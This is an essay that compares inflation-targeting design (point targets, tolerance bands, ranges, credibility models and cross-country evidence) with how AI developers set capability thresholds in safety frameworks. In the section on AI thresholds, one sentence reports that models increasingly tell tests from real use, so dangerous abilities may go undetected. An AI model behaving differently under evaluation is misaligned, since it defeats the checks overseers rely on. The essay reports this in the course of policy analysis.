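# Points or Bands: How Precisely to Set AI Safety Thresholds, and What Inflation Targeting Suggests

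## Inflation targets and AI capability thresholds

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish thresholds: levels of ability at which they will treat a model as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. One of these thresholds depends on a number. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the developer of the Claude models plans extra security and monitoring once AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that figures in a private company report implied a factor of 1.97, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts. What should happen at 1.97? Read literally, nothing, because 1.97 is not 2. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to the second decimal place, and a developer that waits for a clean 2.00 may be waiting on noise. (Anthropic settled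 this case by another route. Five days after METR published, it declared the threshold met because of the progress it expected from future models.)

Central banks have faced a similar problem since 1989, when New Zealand became the first country to adopt an inflation target. A bank that targets 2% inflation has to decide how to treat a result of 2.3%, and whether to target a single number or a range such as 1% to 3%. Economists have studied that choice for decades, using data from dozens of countries. Nobody has comparable data for AI thresholds, so inflation targeting is the natural place to begin.

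### How an inflation target works

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. Government statisticians price a basket of the things households buy and compare its cost with that of a year earlier. If the basket cost $1,000 last May and costs $1,020 this May, inflation is 2%. The measured rate depends partly on what is in the basket. The US target refers to a price index for personal consumption expenditures, while Brazil's index covers households that earn between 1 and 40 times the minimum wage, according to *A short term credibility index for central banks under inflation targeting* (2022). A target therefore consists of a number and a named index. Because the index is public, anyone can check whether the central bank has hit the target.

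In the United States, the central bank chose its own inflation target. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, announced in January 2012 that 2% inflation best fitted its legal mandate. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes the committee's statement that communicating this goal clearly "helps keep longer-term inflation expectations firmly anchored". In other countries, the law governing the central bank or an agreement with the government may set the general goal.

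The bank's main tool is the short-term interest rate. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which makes it harder for firms to raise prices, and inflation falls after a delay. Borio (2024), in *Whither inflation targeting as a global monetary standard?*, defines inflation targeting by three features: a numerical target, the use of interest rates to steer inflation directly rather than through an intermediate goal such as growth of the money supply, and a communication strategy. Communication matters because much of the policy's effect depends on what people believe.

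Suppose a union is negotiating next year's pay. If its members expect prices to rise by 5%, a 5% raise only keeps them where they are, so they will ask for at least that. Their employer, with a wage bill 5% higher and suppliers who are also charging more, raises its own prices. When enough firms and unions do this, they produce roughly the inflation they all expected. Economists write the mechanism down in an equation called the New Keynesian Phillips curve. The version in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) comes to this:

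*d* = β × (expected *d* next period) + κ × *y* + *u*

Here *d* is the gap between inflation and the announced target, *y* is how far output is above its normal level, and *u* is a cost shock such as a jump in oil prices. β and κ are positive constants, with β usually just below 1. If *y* and *u* are zero, β is 0.99, and people expect inflation to be one point above target next period, inflation is already 0.99 points above target now. If people expect inflation to be on target, the first term is zero and the bank has only the shock *u* to deal with.

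It is harder to say how much this helps in a crisis. *Post-COVID Inflation & the Monetary Policy Dilemma* (2023) simulates an economy that goes through a pandemic and then an energy shock. The central bank's inflation target is 2.4%, and long-run expectations are tied almost completely to it. Inflation strayed from the target during the crisis and then came down, mainly because steady expectations held back wages and prices, and only secondarily because of interest rates. The modellers call their starting point optimistic, and it is, because they assumed that the bank had already convinced everybody, which a real central bank has to work to do.

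Borio argues that central banks should go beyond managing inflation expectations and ultimately aim to make them irrelevant. He reasons that when inflation is low enough, people stop paying attention to it, and wages and prices are only loosely linked. Even then, the public has to trust that inflation will stay under control. That trust is *credibility*, the degree to which others believe that the bank will keep its stated commitment.

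### Points, tolerance bands and ranges

In *Point Targets, Tolerance Bands, or Target Ranges?*, Ehrmann (2021) sorts the inflation targets that central banks have announced into the three types named in the title.

A *point target* is a single number. The United States has had one, 2%, since 2012. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve kept the number but loosened the wording, saying that after long periods of low inflation it would aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". It withdrew that language in August 2025 and kept the 2%. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* points out that no study ever established what the public took "moderately" to mean.

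A *tolerance band* is a stated range around a point target within which a central bank accepts misses as normal. Brazil's band extends 1.5 percentage points either side of its target; until 2017 it extended 2 to 2.5 points. With a 3% target and a 1.5-point band, the bank still aims for 3%, but it counts inflation of 4.4% as an acceptable miss and 4.6% as a failure.

A *target range* is an interval with no preferred number inside it. New Zealand has used a range from the start, but since 2012 it has emphasised the midpoint more, which brings it somewhat closer to a point with a band.

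If inflation is 2.8%, a central bank with a 2% point target has missed it by 0.8 percentage points. A bank with the same target and a band of one percentage point on either side has also missed, but by an amount it said in advance it would accept. A bank with a target range of 1% to 3% has met its target and has given no reason to push inflation lower.

Central banks have a good reason to tolerate missing their inflation targets. Interest rates work slowly, and a bank that tried to cancel the whole effect of an oil shock would have to reduce output and employment sharply. In the model of *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, the best policy lets part of each cost shock pass into prices. The right amount depends on estimates of the shock's size and duration, and the bank cannot verify those estimates beforehand or afterwards. An outsider who sees inflation above target therefore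 has difficulty telling sensible tolerance from weakness.

The public may also misread the interval. Ehrmann mentions an *indifference range*, where a central bank would not respond to inflation, and an *operational range*, where it would deliberately aim away from the midpoint for a while. Central banks rarely adopt either, but the Banque de France has warned that people may mistake an ordinary band for one of them, even when a central bank means only that it cannot fine-tune inflation in the short run.

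### What "anchored" means

Inflation expectations are *anchored* when they stay near the announced target even as actual inflation moves away from it. Suppose the target is 2% and inflation climbs from 2% to 6%. Expectations are still anchored if forecasters keep predicting 2% for the year after next, but no longer anchored if they now predict 5%.

Economists usually measure this in two ways, and Ehrmann uses both, with data from ten advanced and ten emerging economies. One is to see how far expectations move with the latest inflation figure. In its simplest form the calculation fits a line,

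expected inflation = *a* + *b* × latest inflation,

and reads off *b*. A *b* of 0 means that forecasters disregard the latest figure, and a *b* of 1 means that every extra point of inflation turns up in full in their forecasts. In the example just given, forecasts rose by three points while inflation rose by four, so *b* is 0.75. Ehrmann looks at forecasts over short and medium horizons, on the ground that the form of the target should matter most there. Two banks may both want 2% in the long run, but the one with a range has more freedom over how quickly it gets there, and forecasters have to guess.

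The other measure is how closely forecasts cluster. Ehrmann measures disagreement among forecasters. *Anchoring of Inflation Expectations* (Grosse-Steffen, 2021) uses the full distribution of private forecasts in 29 countries to measure how much of it lies close to the target, which is a stricter test than agreement. If the target is 2% and ten forecasters all predict 4% month after month, they agree perfectly and do not react to the news, but they have anchored on the wrong number.

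Anchoring is harder to measure when the target is a range. The Banque de France worries that long-run expectations may drift within the range. If forecasts settle at 2.9% under a range of 1% to 3%, they score well on *b* and on agreement and are still within the target, but one bad year would carry them out of it. Closeness to the target also can't be measured without a specific number, which a pure range lacks. So a finding that some form of target "anchors better" means little unless one knows which measure the economist used.

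### AI thresholds as if-then promises

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and responds to severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

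The core of a framework is a conditional promise, which Anthropic (2026) calls an if-then commitment. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous (the *capability threshold*), tests its models for that ability, and applies a stated safeguard if a model shows it. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic keeps in place filters on the model's use, access controls, and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to these protections whatever its competitors do. The company also lists more demanding measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but it does not promise to take them alone.

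The test is the weakest part of an AI capability threshold. A central bank reads its inflation rate off a published index, but Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a much vaguer result than a measurement above a set level. Measuring prices does not change them, but Bengio and colleagues also find that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may escape notice.

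Developers and lawmakers can also set thresholds on things other than capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes the main types:

- A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen.
- A risk threshold caps the estimated likelihood and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.
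- A compute threshold counts the computation that went into training the model.

Compute thresholds are the easiest to measure but the least closely tied to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model below the threshold and a harmless model can fall above it. Risk is what everyone cares about, but AI has no record of failures like aviation's from which to estimate it. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, and developers use them most. Anthropic lists its doubling test among its capability thresholds, although the test measures a speed.

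Advance commitment has some of the same benefits in both fields. The Forum argues that without thresholds set beforehand, decisions about safeguards become ad hoc and outsiders have less to hold a developer to. Borio credits inflation targets with focusing decisions inside the central bank and giving outsiders a standard for judging its performance. However, public belief in a central bank's promise itself lowers inflation. Belief in an AI developer's promise doesn't make its model safer, though it can change what other parties do. Anthropic, for example, has tied a set of commitments to whether it can be confident that competitors are doing the same, and such an arrangement depends on developers finding each other's promises credible.

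### Two meanings of "band"

In monetary policy, a band is normally a tolerance, a range on either side of the target within which the central bank accepts misses. People who write about safety often want an interval for the opposite purpose, to start action before anyone reaches a level thought dangerous. A *safety margin* lies only below that level and extends down to the *early trigger*, the point at which action starts.

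Suppose a developer sets a limit at a doubling of the pace of progress and adds an interval of 0.2. The table shows what the developer would do at three measured speeds under each type of interval.

| Rule | Pace of 1.7 | Pace of 1.97 | Pace of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at 2, no interval | No action | No action | Action |
| Limit at 2, tolerance of 0.2 either side | No action | No action | No action |
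| Limit at 2, safety margin of 0.2 below | No action | Action | Action |

A developer acts later with a tolerance than it would under the limit alone, and earlier with a margin. Someone who concludes that AI thresholds should have bands because bands help central banks could therefore be recommending either of two opposite rules.

In his lecture, Borio argues that central banks should be more tolerant of inflation moderately below target and should keep safety margins, meaning room to cut interest rates in the next recession. The tolerance helps create the margin, because a bank that accepts slightly low inflation doesn't have to use up its rate cuts trying to raise it. This relationship does not transfer to limits on dangerous AI capability, where tolerance above the limit uses up any margin there was.

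It also matters whether a published number marks the upper or lower end of the safety margin. Anthropic's policy says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds ahead of the doubling test, with less demanding safeguards. That would make 2 the upper level, with the early trigger still to be written. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) already treats the existing threshold as an early warning. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by mid-July 2026, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

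## Theory: when a precise promise is believed and when a range is

A target of any form works only if people believe it, and they can have good reason not to. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to live there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, paying for dams is better than letting them flood, so the government will pay. People expect this, so they build on the plain anyway, and the government pays for the dams.

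Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, in which a promise that is best when made becomes tempting to break later. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on what society wants, that policymakers know what their actions will do, and that people forecast sensibly. Even then, the government does worse by choosing the best action each time than by committing in advance, because people act on what they expect it to choose. A law against building on the plain would fix the problem, and patents work in a similar way. Once an invention exists, society gains if everyone may copy it, but fewer people would invent anything if they expected that. An AI developer that had promised to withhold a dangerous model would face a similar temptation once it had paid to train one.

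### The temptation to surprise

A central bank's temptation is surprise inflation. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed wages, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the US public debt at around $1 trillion, so that one point of surprise inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion. In its simplest form, their model gives the bank this loss to minimise:

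loss = ½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, and *b* is the benefit of each point of surprise inflation. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. Zero is the ideal rate in this formula, but the formula works the same way if π is the distance from a 2% target.

If *b* = 4, then once people have fixed their expectations, an extra point of inflation brings the bank a benefit of 4 and a loss equal to the current rate, π. So the bank raises inflation until π reaches 4%. People know this and expect 4%, so the inflation surprises no one and the bank gains nothing from it.

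| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has to keep to zero, and people know it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The bank is free to choose, and people know it | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| People trust a promise of zero, and the bank breaks it | 0% | 4% | −8 |

The bank gains most by breaking a promise that people trust (a negative loss is a gain), but it cannot keep fooling people who understand its incentives, and trying to do so leaves everyone with the worst result.

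Reputation can replace a law, up to a point. Barro and Gordon suppose that people trust the bank until it surprises them, then expect 4% for one period, and then forgive it. If the bank breaks a promise of zero, it gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period. Future losses count for a little less than present ones, so the bank breaks its promise, and nobody believes it in the first place. A less ambitious promise can survive. If the bank gives next period's losses a weight *q*, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is

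π* = *b*(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

With *b* = 4 and *q* = 0.9, the lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is about 0.2%. For an impatient bank with *q* = 0.5, it is 1.3%. A promise of a single number can therefore be perfectly credible if keeping it is worth more to the bank than breaking it.

These figures depend heavily on how long people withhold their trust after a broken promise. If they did so for two periods instead of one, a bank with *q* = 0.9 would face a future loss worth 13.7 and would keep even a promise of zero inflation. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to say how long the punishment lasts.

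### Why vague talk might be more credible

The bank in that model has no private information. Real central banks know more than the public does about their own plans, and Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, asked how much of this they can credibly reveal when they could lie without penalty. He concluded that the Federal Reserve cannot credibly state its exact goals, but it can credibly give ranges that contain them.

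Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, shows how this works with a regulator and a commercial bank. Only the regulator knows its preferred level of risk for the bank, which lies between 0 and 1. The bank wants a level 1/24 higher. If the regulator truthfully says 0.50, the bank chooses 0.54, so the regulator is tempted to say 0.46. The bank expects this and adds more, the regulator lowers its number further, and soon the bank can learn nothing from it.

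Now suppose the regulator can only say "low" (0 to 1/2), "medium" (1/2 to 5/6) or "high" (5/6 to 1). The bank takes the middle of the interval and adds its 1/24, which gives 0.29, 0.71 or 0.96. A regulator who prefers 0.60 would like the bank to choose a little less than 0.71. But the only way to lower the bank's choice is to say "low", and then the bank chooses 0.29, which is much further from 0.60. The regulator tells the truth because any lie would move the bank's choice too far.

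*Can the government talk cheap?* (Conlon, 1994) describes Stein's own model, in which the Federal Reserve has a secret exchange-rate goal and wants the public to believe that the goal is twice as large as it is. The temptation to exaggerate grows with the goal, so the Fed has to be vaguer about larger goals to be believed. If the first credible range runs from 0 to 1, the second runs from 1 to 6 and the third from 6 to 35.

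Conlon objects that nothing in the model forces the speaker to stick to those intervals. Haubrich's regulator could say "between 5/12 and 5/6" instead of "medium". A bank that believed this would choose 0.67 instead of 0.71, which is better for a regulator who prefers 0.60. After a few such adjustments, the bank would learn to discount what the regulator says, and the intervals would fail just as the exact numbers did. The scheme survives only if any unfamiliar wording makes people change their beliefs abruptly, which Conlon finds implausible. Haubrich adds that in a large audience of different banks, abrupt reactions would tend to average out. He calls cheap talk an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" reason for vagueness.

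*When and how much to talk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, disagrees with Stein more directly. It finds that imprecise announcements are meaningful only if the central bank can be constrained in some way, and that this can greatly reduce its flexibility. A legislated target range answers part of Conlon's objection, because the bank cannot redraw the range every month at its convenience. But the law then helps make the range credible, whereas Stein wanted vagueness alone to do so.

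Stein's argument fits a target range better than a tolerance band, because it concerns a bank that announces a range but keeps its exact goal within that range private. A bank that announces 2% give or take one point has already named its exact goal, so it needs some other reason for people to believe it.

Imprecision has other uses in more recent models. In *Reputation for Confidence* (Gati and Handlan, 2025), the central bank is vague about its forecasts because the public misjudges how sure the bank is of them. Gati and Handlan compared the model with internal Federal Reserve documents and newspapers and found that it largely fits, though the Federal Reserve adjusts less to its reputation than the model predicts. *What Kind of Transparency?* returns to a setting like Barro and Gordon's and finds that public uncertainty about the inflation target can ease the commitment problem, so a clearer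 target may not always be better.

### A cap with freedom beneath it

If the law can bind a central bank, the next question is how tightly it should. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, study a bank that knows something about the economy that the public does not. This gives it a good reason to want freedom, and also an excuse, since it can always claim that conditions call for more inflation. In their main example the loss is

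½[(*U* + πᵉ − π)² + (π − θ)²].

The first bracket is unemployment, which equals its natural rate *U* minus any surprise inflation. The second is the gap between inflation and θ, the inflation rate that best suits current conditions. Only the bank observes θ. A higher *U* makes surprise inflation more tempting, while a wider spread of θ makes the bank's private knowledge more valuable.

Suppose *U* is 1.5 and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere from −4 to 4. Working through the formula gives the following results.

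| Rule | Inflation | Average inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0% | 0% | 3.79 |
| Complete freedom | −0.5% to 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.58 |
| Freedom below a cap of 1% | −1% to 1% | 0.5% | 3.00 |

The cap works better because the bank has a motive to exaggerate the need for inflation but none to exaggerate the need for restraint, so society can let it choose low rates freely. The cap also lowers the inflation that people expect, which helps even in the years when the cap does not bind, about half of them in this example.

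As the temptation grows, the best cap falls. Once *U* reaches 4 in the example, the cap binds whatever the bank knows, and a fixed inflation rate does best. A fixed rate is also best if the bank knows nothing that the public doesn't, because discretion then has no benefit to offset the temptation. Athey and colleagues use this result to challenge people who think that central banks in advanced countries have little special knowledge but should still have wide discretion.

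Athey and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, making the rule depend on the past does not improve it. For instance, it does not help to allow high inflation this year in exchange for a stricter limit next year. The only way to punish the bank later is to impose worse policy, which hurts society as much as it hurts the bank. Their proof requires that θ in one period be independent of θ in the next, that a higher θ make the bank want more inflation, and that the probabilities of different values of θ follow a fairly regular pattern, such as an even spread. They also give examples with irregular patterns in which the best rule does depend on the past.

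Athey and colleagues note that a legislated range would work just as well as a cap. The bottom of the range has no effect in their model, since the bank is never tempted to set inflation too low. The theory therefore supports a limit in the direction the bank is tempted to go, and it gives no reason to forgive a bank that exceeds the limit. It doesn't address accidental breaches, because the bank in the model controls inflation exactly. The cap also doesn't cover rare emergencies, for which they assume a bank needs some way out.

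### Bands as contracts

A real central bank often misses by accident, and a limit needs a penalty for breaching it. One solution is to pay central bankers by results. In Barro and Gordon's example with *b* = 4, a fine of 4 for every point of inflation cancels the benefit of surprise, and the bank chooses zero. Walsh showed in 1995 that such a contract can in principle remove the problem completely if central bankers care about their pay. These contracts are rare, if they exist at all.

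Mishkin and Westelius (2008), in *Inflation Band Targeting and Optimal Inflation Contracts*, argue that a band achieves many of the benefits of these contracts and is more practical. The central bank in their model faces the same temptation as Barro and Gordon's. They also compare the band with another textbook remedy, appointing a "conservative" central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

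A band can act as a contract because the bank does not know exactly where inflation will end. Suppose shocks with a standard deviation of one point push inflation above or below the bank's aim, so that about two-thirds of misses are smaller than a point. The bank pays a fixed penalty, in the same units as its loss, if inflation ends above 1%. Aiming higher makes the penalty more likely. With *b* = 4, a penalty of about 16.5 is enough to make the bank aim at zero.

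A ceiling at 2% requires a much heavier penalty, about 74, because a small increase in the bank's aim hardly changes the chance of a breach. But a bank that aims at zero would breach it in only 2% of years, compared with 16% for the lower ceiling. A wider band therefore penalizes an honest bank less often, but it needs a harsher penalty to deter a bank that is tempted to aim higher.

Adding a floor can weaken the bank's incentive to keep inflation low. If the bank also incurs a penalty of 16.5 when inflation falls below −1%, aiming slightly above zero makes a breach at the bottom less likely and a breach at the top more likely. Near the middle of the band these two effects cancel, and the bank aims about half a point too high. A symmetric band therefore restrains a one-sided temptation poorly, unless whoever sets the band puts its centre below the inflation rate they want.

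Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study limits on government deficits when the available penalties are capped. In their model, the best scheme imposes either no penalty or the largest one possible. Under a condition on how shocks are distributed, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any violation. If penalties are weak and very large shocks are rare, the best rule lets the government break the limit when such a shock comes, because loosening the limit enough to prevent every breach would do more harm than the occasional breach does.

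*Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (Halac and Yared, 2020) applies similar reasoning to a central bank whose inflation cap nobody outside the bank enforces. The bank normally keeps inflation under the cap because it fears that a breach would bring a spell of high expected inflation. Extreme political pressure can still push inflation over the cap. During the spell that follows, the cap is replaced by a floor, and expectations come down and the cap returns only after the bank chooses high enough inflation. Halac and Yared interpret the spell as a temporary abandonment of rules. If a central bank drops its target for a while, that doesn't show that the target never constrained it, because in this model the threat of such a spell is what makes the cap work in normal times.

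### Whether to act inside the band

Orphanides and Wieland (2000), in *Inflation zone targeting*, show when a central bank should treat misses inside its target zone differently from misses outside it. One case is a society that cares little about inflation as long as it stays within, say, 1% to 3%, but minds more the further it moves outside. The other is an economy in which booms and slumps barely affect inflation inside the zone. In either case, the bank should depart from the usual policy of responding in proportion to every miss. They calculated the best policies for economies resembling the United States and the euro area, and examined how the width of the zone depends on uncertainty, the structure of the economy, and how much policymakers value stable output.

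Le Bihan, Marx and Matheron (2021), in *Inflation tolerance ranges in the New Keynesian model*, reach the less permissive conclusion that a central bank should respond to inflation even inside its range. In their model, the bank responds more strongly to inflation outside the range than to inflation near the target. The Phillips curve in the previous section suggests why some response is needed inside the range too. Expected inflation feeds almost fully into actual inflation, so if the bank ignores inflation inside the range, expectations of above-target inflation can become self-fulfilling.

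The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions. Orphanides and Wieland build a flat region into people's preferences or into the economy, while Le Bihan and colleagues use a standard model that has neither. Anyone who recommends that a bank relax inside its band therefore has to show that one of those flat regions exists, and the bank's announcement of a band isn't evidence that it does.

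### What a miss reveals

The public usually cannot tell whether high inflation comes from bad luck or from a central bank that has given in to the temptation to inflate. Barro and Gordon suggest that people would then stop trusting the bank if inflation exceeded some cut-off.

Suppose a committed bank aims at 2% inflation and a lax one aims at 4%, and shocks again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Inflation exceeds 3% in about 16% of years under the committed bank and about 84% under the lax one, so a breach is 5.3 times as likely under the lax bank. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the bank was lax should raise that to 37% after one breach, and to 76% after two in a row if the shocks are independent.

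Missing an exact point reveals almost nothing about whether a bank is committed to its target. If statisticians report inflation to one decimal place, the committed bank misses 2.0% in 96% of years and the lax bank in more than 99%. After a miss, the same observer's suspicion that the bank is lax would rise only from 10% to 10.3%. A band is therefore far more useful than a point when the observer learns only whether the bank hit or missed its target.

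The position of the edge matters as well.

| Upper edge | Committed bank exceeds it | Lax bank exceeds it | How much likelier under the lax bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 31% | 93% | 3 times |
| 3% | 16% | 84% | 5.3 times |
| 4% | 2% | 50% | 22 times |

Breaching a wide band is stronger evidence that a bank is lax, but a lax bank also stays inside a wide band more often. Larger shocks make a breach weaker evidence. If their standard deviation doubles to two points, a breach of the 3% edge is only 2.2 times as likely under the lax bank, so the public should be more forgiving of a breach in a turbulent year.

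However, observers also see the inflation figure itself, which contains more information than the verdict. In this example, a reading of 2.9% is slight evidence for the committed bank, 3.1% is slight evidence for the lax one, and 4% is strong evidence for the lax one. The evidence changes only slightly as inflation crosses 3%. A careful observer who knew all the probabilities would need no band. The argument for a band is that it gives many less careful observers an agreed point at which to react, and Barro and Gordon's punishment works only if people react together.

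With an edge at 3%, even an honest bank would lose its reputation through bad luck about once every six years. Barro and Gordon conclude that when such accidents happen, the punishment should probably end at some point. In their model without accidents, the harshest punishment looked best because it never had to be carried out. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, makes the related point that the public's trust breaks down less often when policies are easy to monitor.

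*Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2022) compares rules based on a central bank's policy choice, such as its interest rate, with rules based on results, such as inflation. Judging the bank by results works better only if it has precise enough information about the economy, since otherwise it takes the blame for shocks it could not foresee. The best rule combines the two, giving the bank more room in its choice of policy as long as inflation stays within its limit.

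The arithmetic of breaches is also weak because it holds the lax bank's aim fixed at 4%. A lax bank that knows the edge is at 3% can aim at 2.9%. Inflation would then exceed 3% in 46% of years instead of 84%, and a breach would be only 2.9 times as likely as under a committed bank. The public would take longer to discover that the bank was lax, and in the meantime inflation would average almost a percentage point above target.

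## Cross-country studies of how target form affects expectations

In theory, a target range could make inflation expectations more stable, because the central bank will miss it less often than a point, or less stable, because it leaves the bank free to let inflation vary. Economists have compared countries to find out which it does.

An early study, *Definition of Price Stability, Range and Point Inflation Targets* (Castelnuovo, Nicoletti-Altimari and Rodríguez-Palenzuela, 2003), compared surveys of long-term inflation forecasts in 15 industrial countries since the early 1990s. It measured how much the forecasts fluctuated and whether they changed along with short-term forecasts. Long-term expectations were stable everywhere except Japan, and it made no visible difference whether a central bank announced a point or a range. It was also unclear whether a central bank needed a numerical target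 at all, since neither the United States nor Japan had one at the time, and American expectations were among the steadiest in the sample while Japanese ones were relatively volatile.

Fifteen countries over about a decade is a small sample, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Since then, central banks have tried more forms of target and have missed their targets by more and for longer, especially after the 2008 financial crisis, so later researchers had more variation to study.

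### How far forecasts move with the latest figure

Ehrmann tested what he calls the flexibility hypothesis, that intervals loosen expectations, and the credibility-enhancement hypothesis, that intervals tighten them.

He takes his forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters every month. The forecasts cover 20 economies, each from three years before the country adopted an inflation target to February 2020. Forecasters predict inflation for the current and the next calendar year, so a "next-year" forecast is for a period about 18 months ahead on average, which is roughly how long interest rates take to affect inflation.

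Ehrmann then estimated *b*, how much forecasts rise when the latest inflation figure is one point higher, separately for each form of target. Many banks had announced targets well below inflation at the time, so he left out the early years of each target, until inflation had averaged within one point of it for two years. In the remaining years, inflation strayed more than a point from target about equally often under all three forms. This check matters because if shocks lasted longer in countries with point targets, forecasters there would be right to pay more attention to the latest figure, however much they trusted the bank.

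An extra point of inflation raised next-year forecasts by 0.64 points before countries adopted inflation targets and by 0.40 points afterwards. The table shows how the second figure varies.

| Response of next-year forecasts to one extra point of inflation | Point target | Point with tolerance band | Target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 economies | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Advanced economies | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
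| Emerging economies | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Advanced economies, inflation near target | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Advanced economies, inflation far from target | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

In the data for all 20 economies, a rise in inflation of two percentage points lifts next-year forecasts by 0.9 percentage points under a point target, 0.8 under a tolerance band and 0.4 under a range. The range looks about twice as good as either alternative, while a band around a point does hardly better than the point alone.

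The advantage of ranges over points is less certain than the pooled results suggest. Among advanced economies alone, or emerging ones alone, it shrinks to about 0.1, which is small enough to be chance. The advantage of ranges over tolerance bands holds in both groups. Some of the larger gap between ranges and points comes from countries that were bringing high inflation down in stages. Colombia, for instance, lowered its point target from 15% in 1999 to 6% by 2002. Inflation and forecasts fall together as the target falls, so forecasters seem to be reacting to recent inflation when they may only be following the target. After Ehrmann removed such periods, the figure for point targets dropped from 0.45 to 0.36, while the figure for ranges stayed at 0.22.

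Ehrmann also compared periods when inflation was far from target with calmer ones. He counted inflation as far from target if, in at least six of the previous twelve months, it had been outside the interval or more than a percentage point away from a point target. In advanced economies with point targets, forecasts responded about 65% more strongly to the latest inflation figure in those periods than in calm ones. In those with ranges, forecasts responded less strongly than in calm periods. He concludes that large, repeated misses seriously damage the credibility of a point target, while a bank with an interval loses little credibility.

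His other measure, disagreement among forecasters, produced a different ranking. Forecasters disagreed least under tolerance bands, though in advanced economies the form of the target hardly mattered. In emerging economies they disagreed most under ranges, where the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of next-year forecasts was 0.34 points wider than under tolerance bands. The gap widened most when inflation left the range. Ehrmann takes this as a sign that missing a range is particularly harmful in emerging economies, perhaps because a central bank looks worse when it misses by more than it has said is permissible.

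This is the only result that favours the flexibility hypothesis, which Ehrmann otherwise regards as refuted, and it comes from very few countries. By his classification, only the Philippines, Poland and Thailand, of the ten emerging economies, ever had a pure range. Thailand accounts for 178 of the 286 months, before he excludes the early years. Overall, he concludes that intervals have some benefits, but that no form beats the others in every test and that central banks have other ways to anchor expectations.

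### How close forecasts stay to the number

Grosse-Steffen looked further ahead, at forecasts two to six years out, and measured how many forecasters expected inflation to be on target. He counted a forecast as on target if it fell within 0.1 percentage points of the target or of the middle of the range, so between 1.9% and 2.1% for a 2% target. His data cover 12 advanced and 17 emerging economies from 2005 to 2020.

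Consensus Economics publishes only the average, spread, lowest and highest of its long-term forecasts, not the individual forecasts. Grosse-Steffen therefore used these figures to fit a bell-shaped curve that can lean to one side, and calculated how much of it lay within the narrow interval. He checked the method on next-year forecasts, for which the individual answers are available. The curves put about 12% of forecasts within the interval when the true share was 17%, but the estimated and true shares moved closely together. By this method, 15% of forecasts two years ahead and 27% of forecasts six years ahead were within the interval.

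He compared pure ranges with point targets and with what he calls hybrids, which include points with tolerance bands and ranges with an emphasised midpoint. He controlled for recent swings in inflation, the quality of each country's regulation, the year, and permanent differences between countries.

| Forecast horizon | Hybrid compared with pure range | Point compared with pure range |
|---|---|---|
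| 2 years | +11 percentage points | +8 percentage points |
| 4 years | +17 | +15 |
| 6 years | +15 | +22 |

These differences are large relative to the average share, which is between 15% and 27%. Grosse-Steffen's appendix shows statistically significant differences between points and hybrids at two horizons, with hybrids ahead at three years and points ahead at six, although he writes that there are none. Both did better than pure ranges at every horizon.

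He also compared numerical targets with looser definitions of price stability, such as the euro area's old aim of keeping inflation below, but close to, 2%. Having a single number to focus on raised the share of forecasters on target by 7 to 9 percentage points, but a numerical target did not by itself bring forecasts closer to the goal. The comparison group is tiny, however, consisting of the euro area and, before 2012, the United States and Japan.

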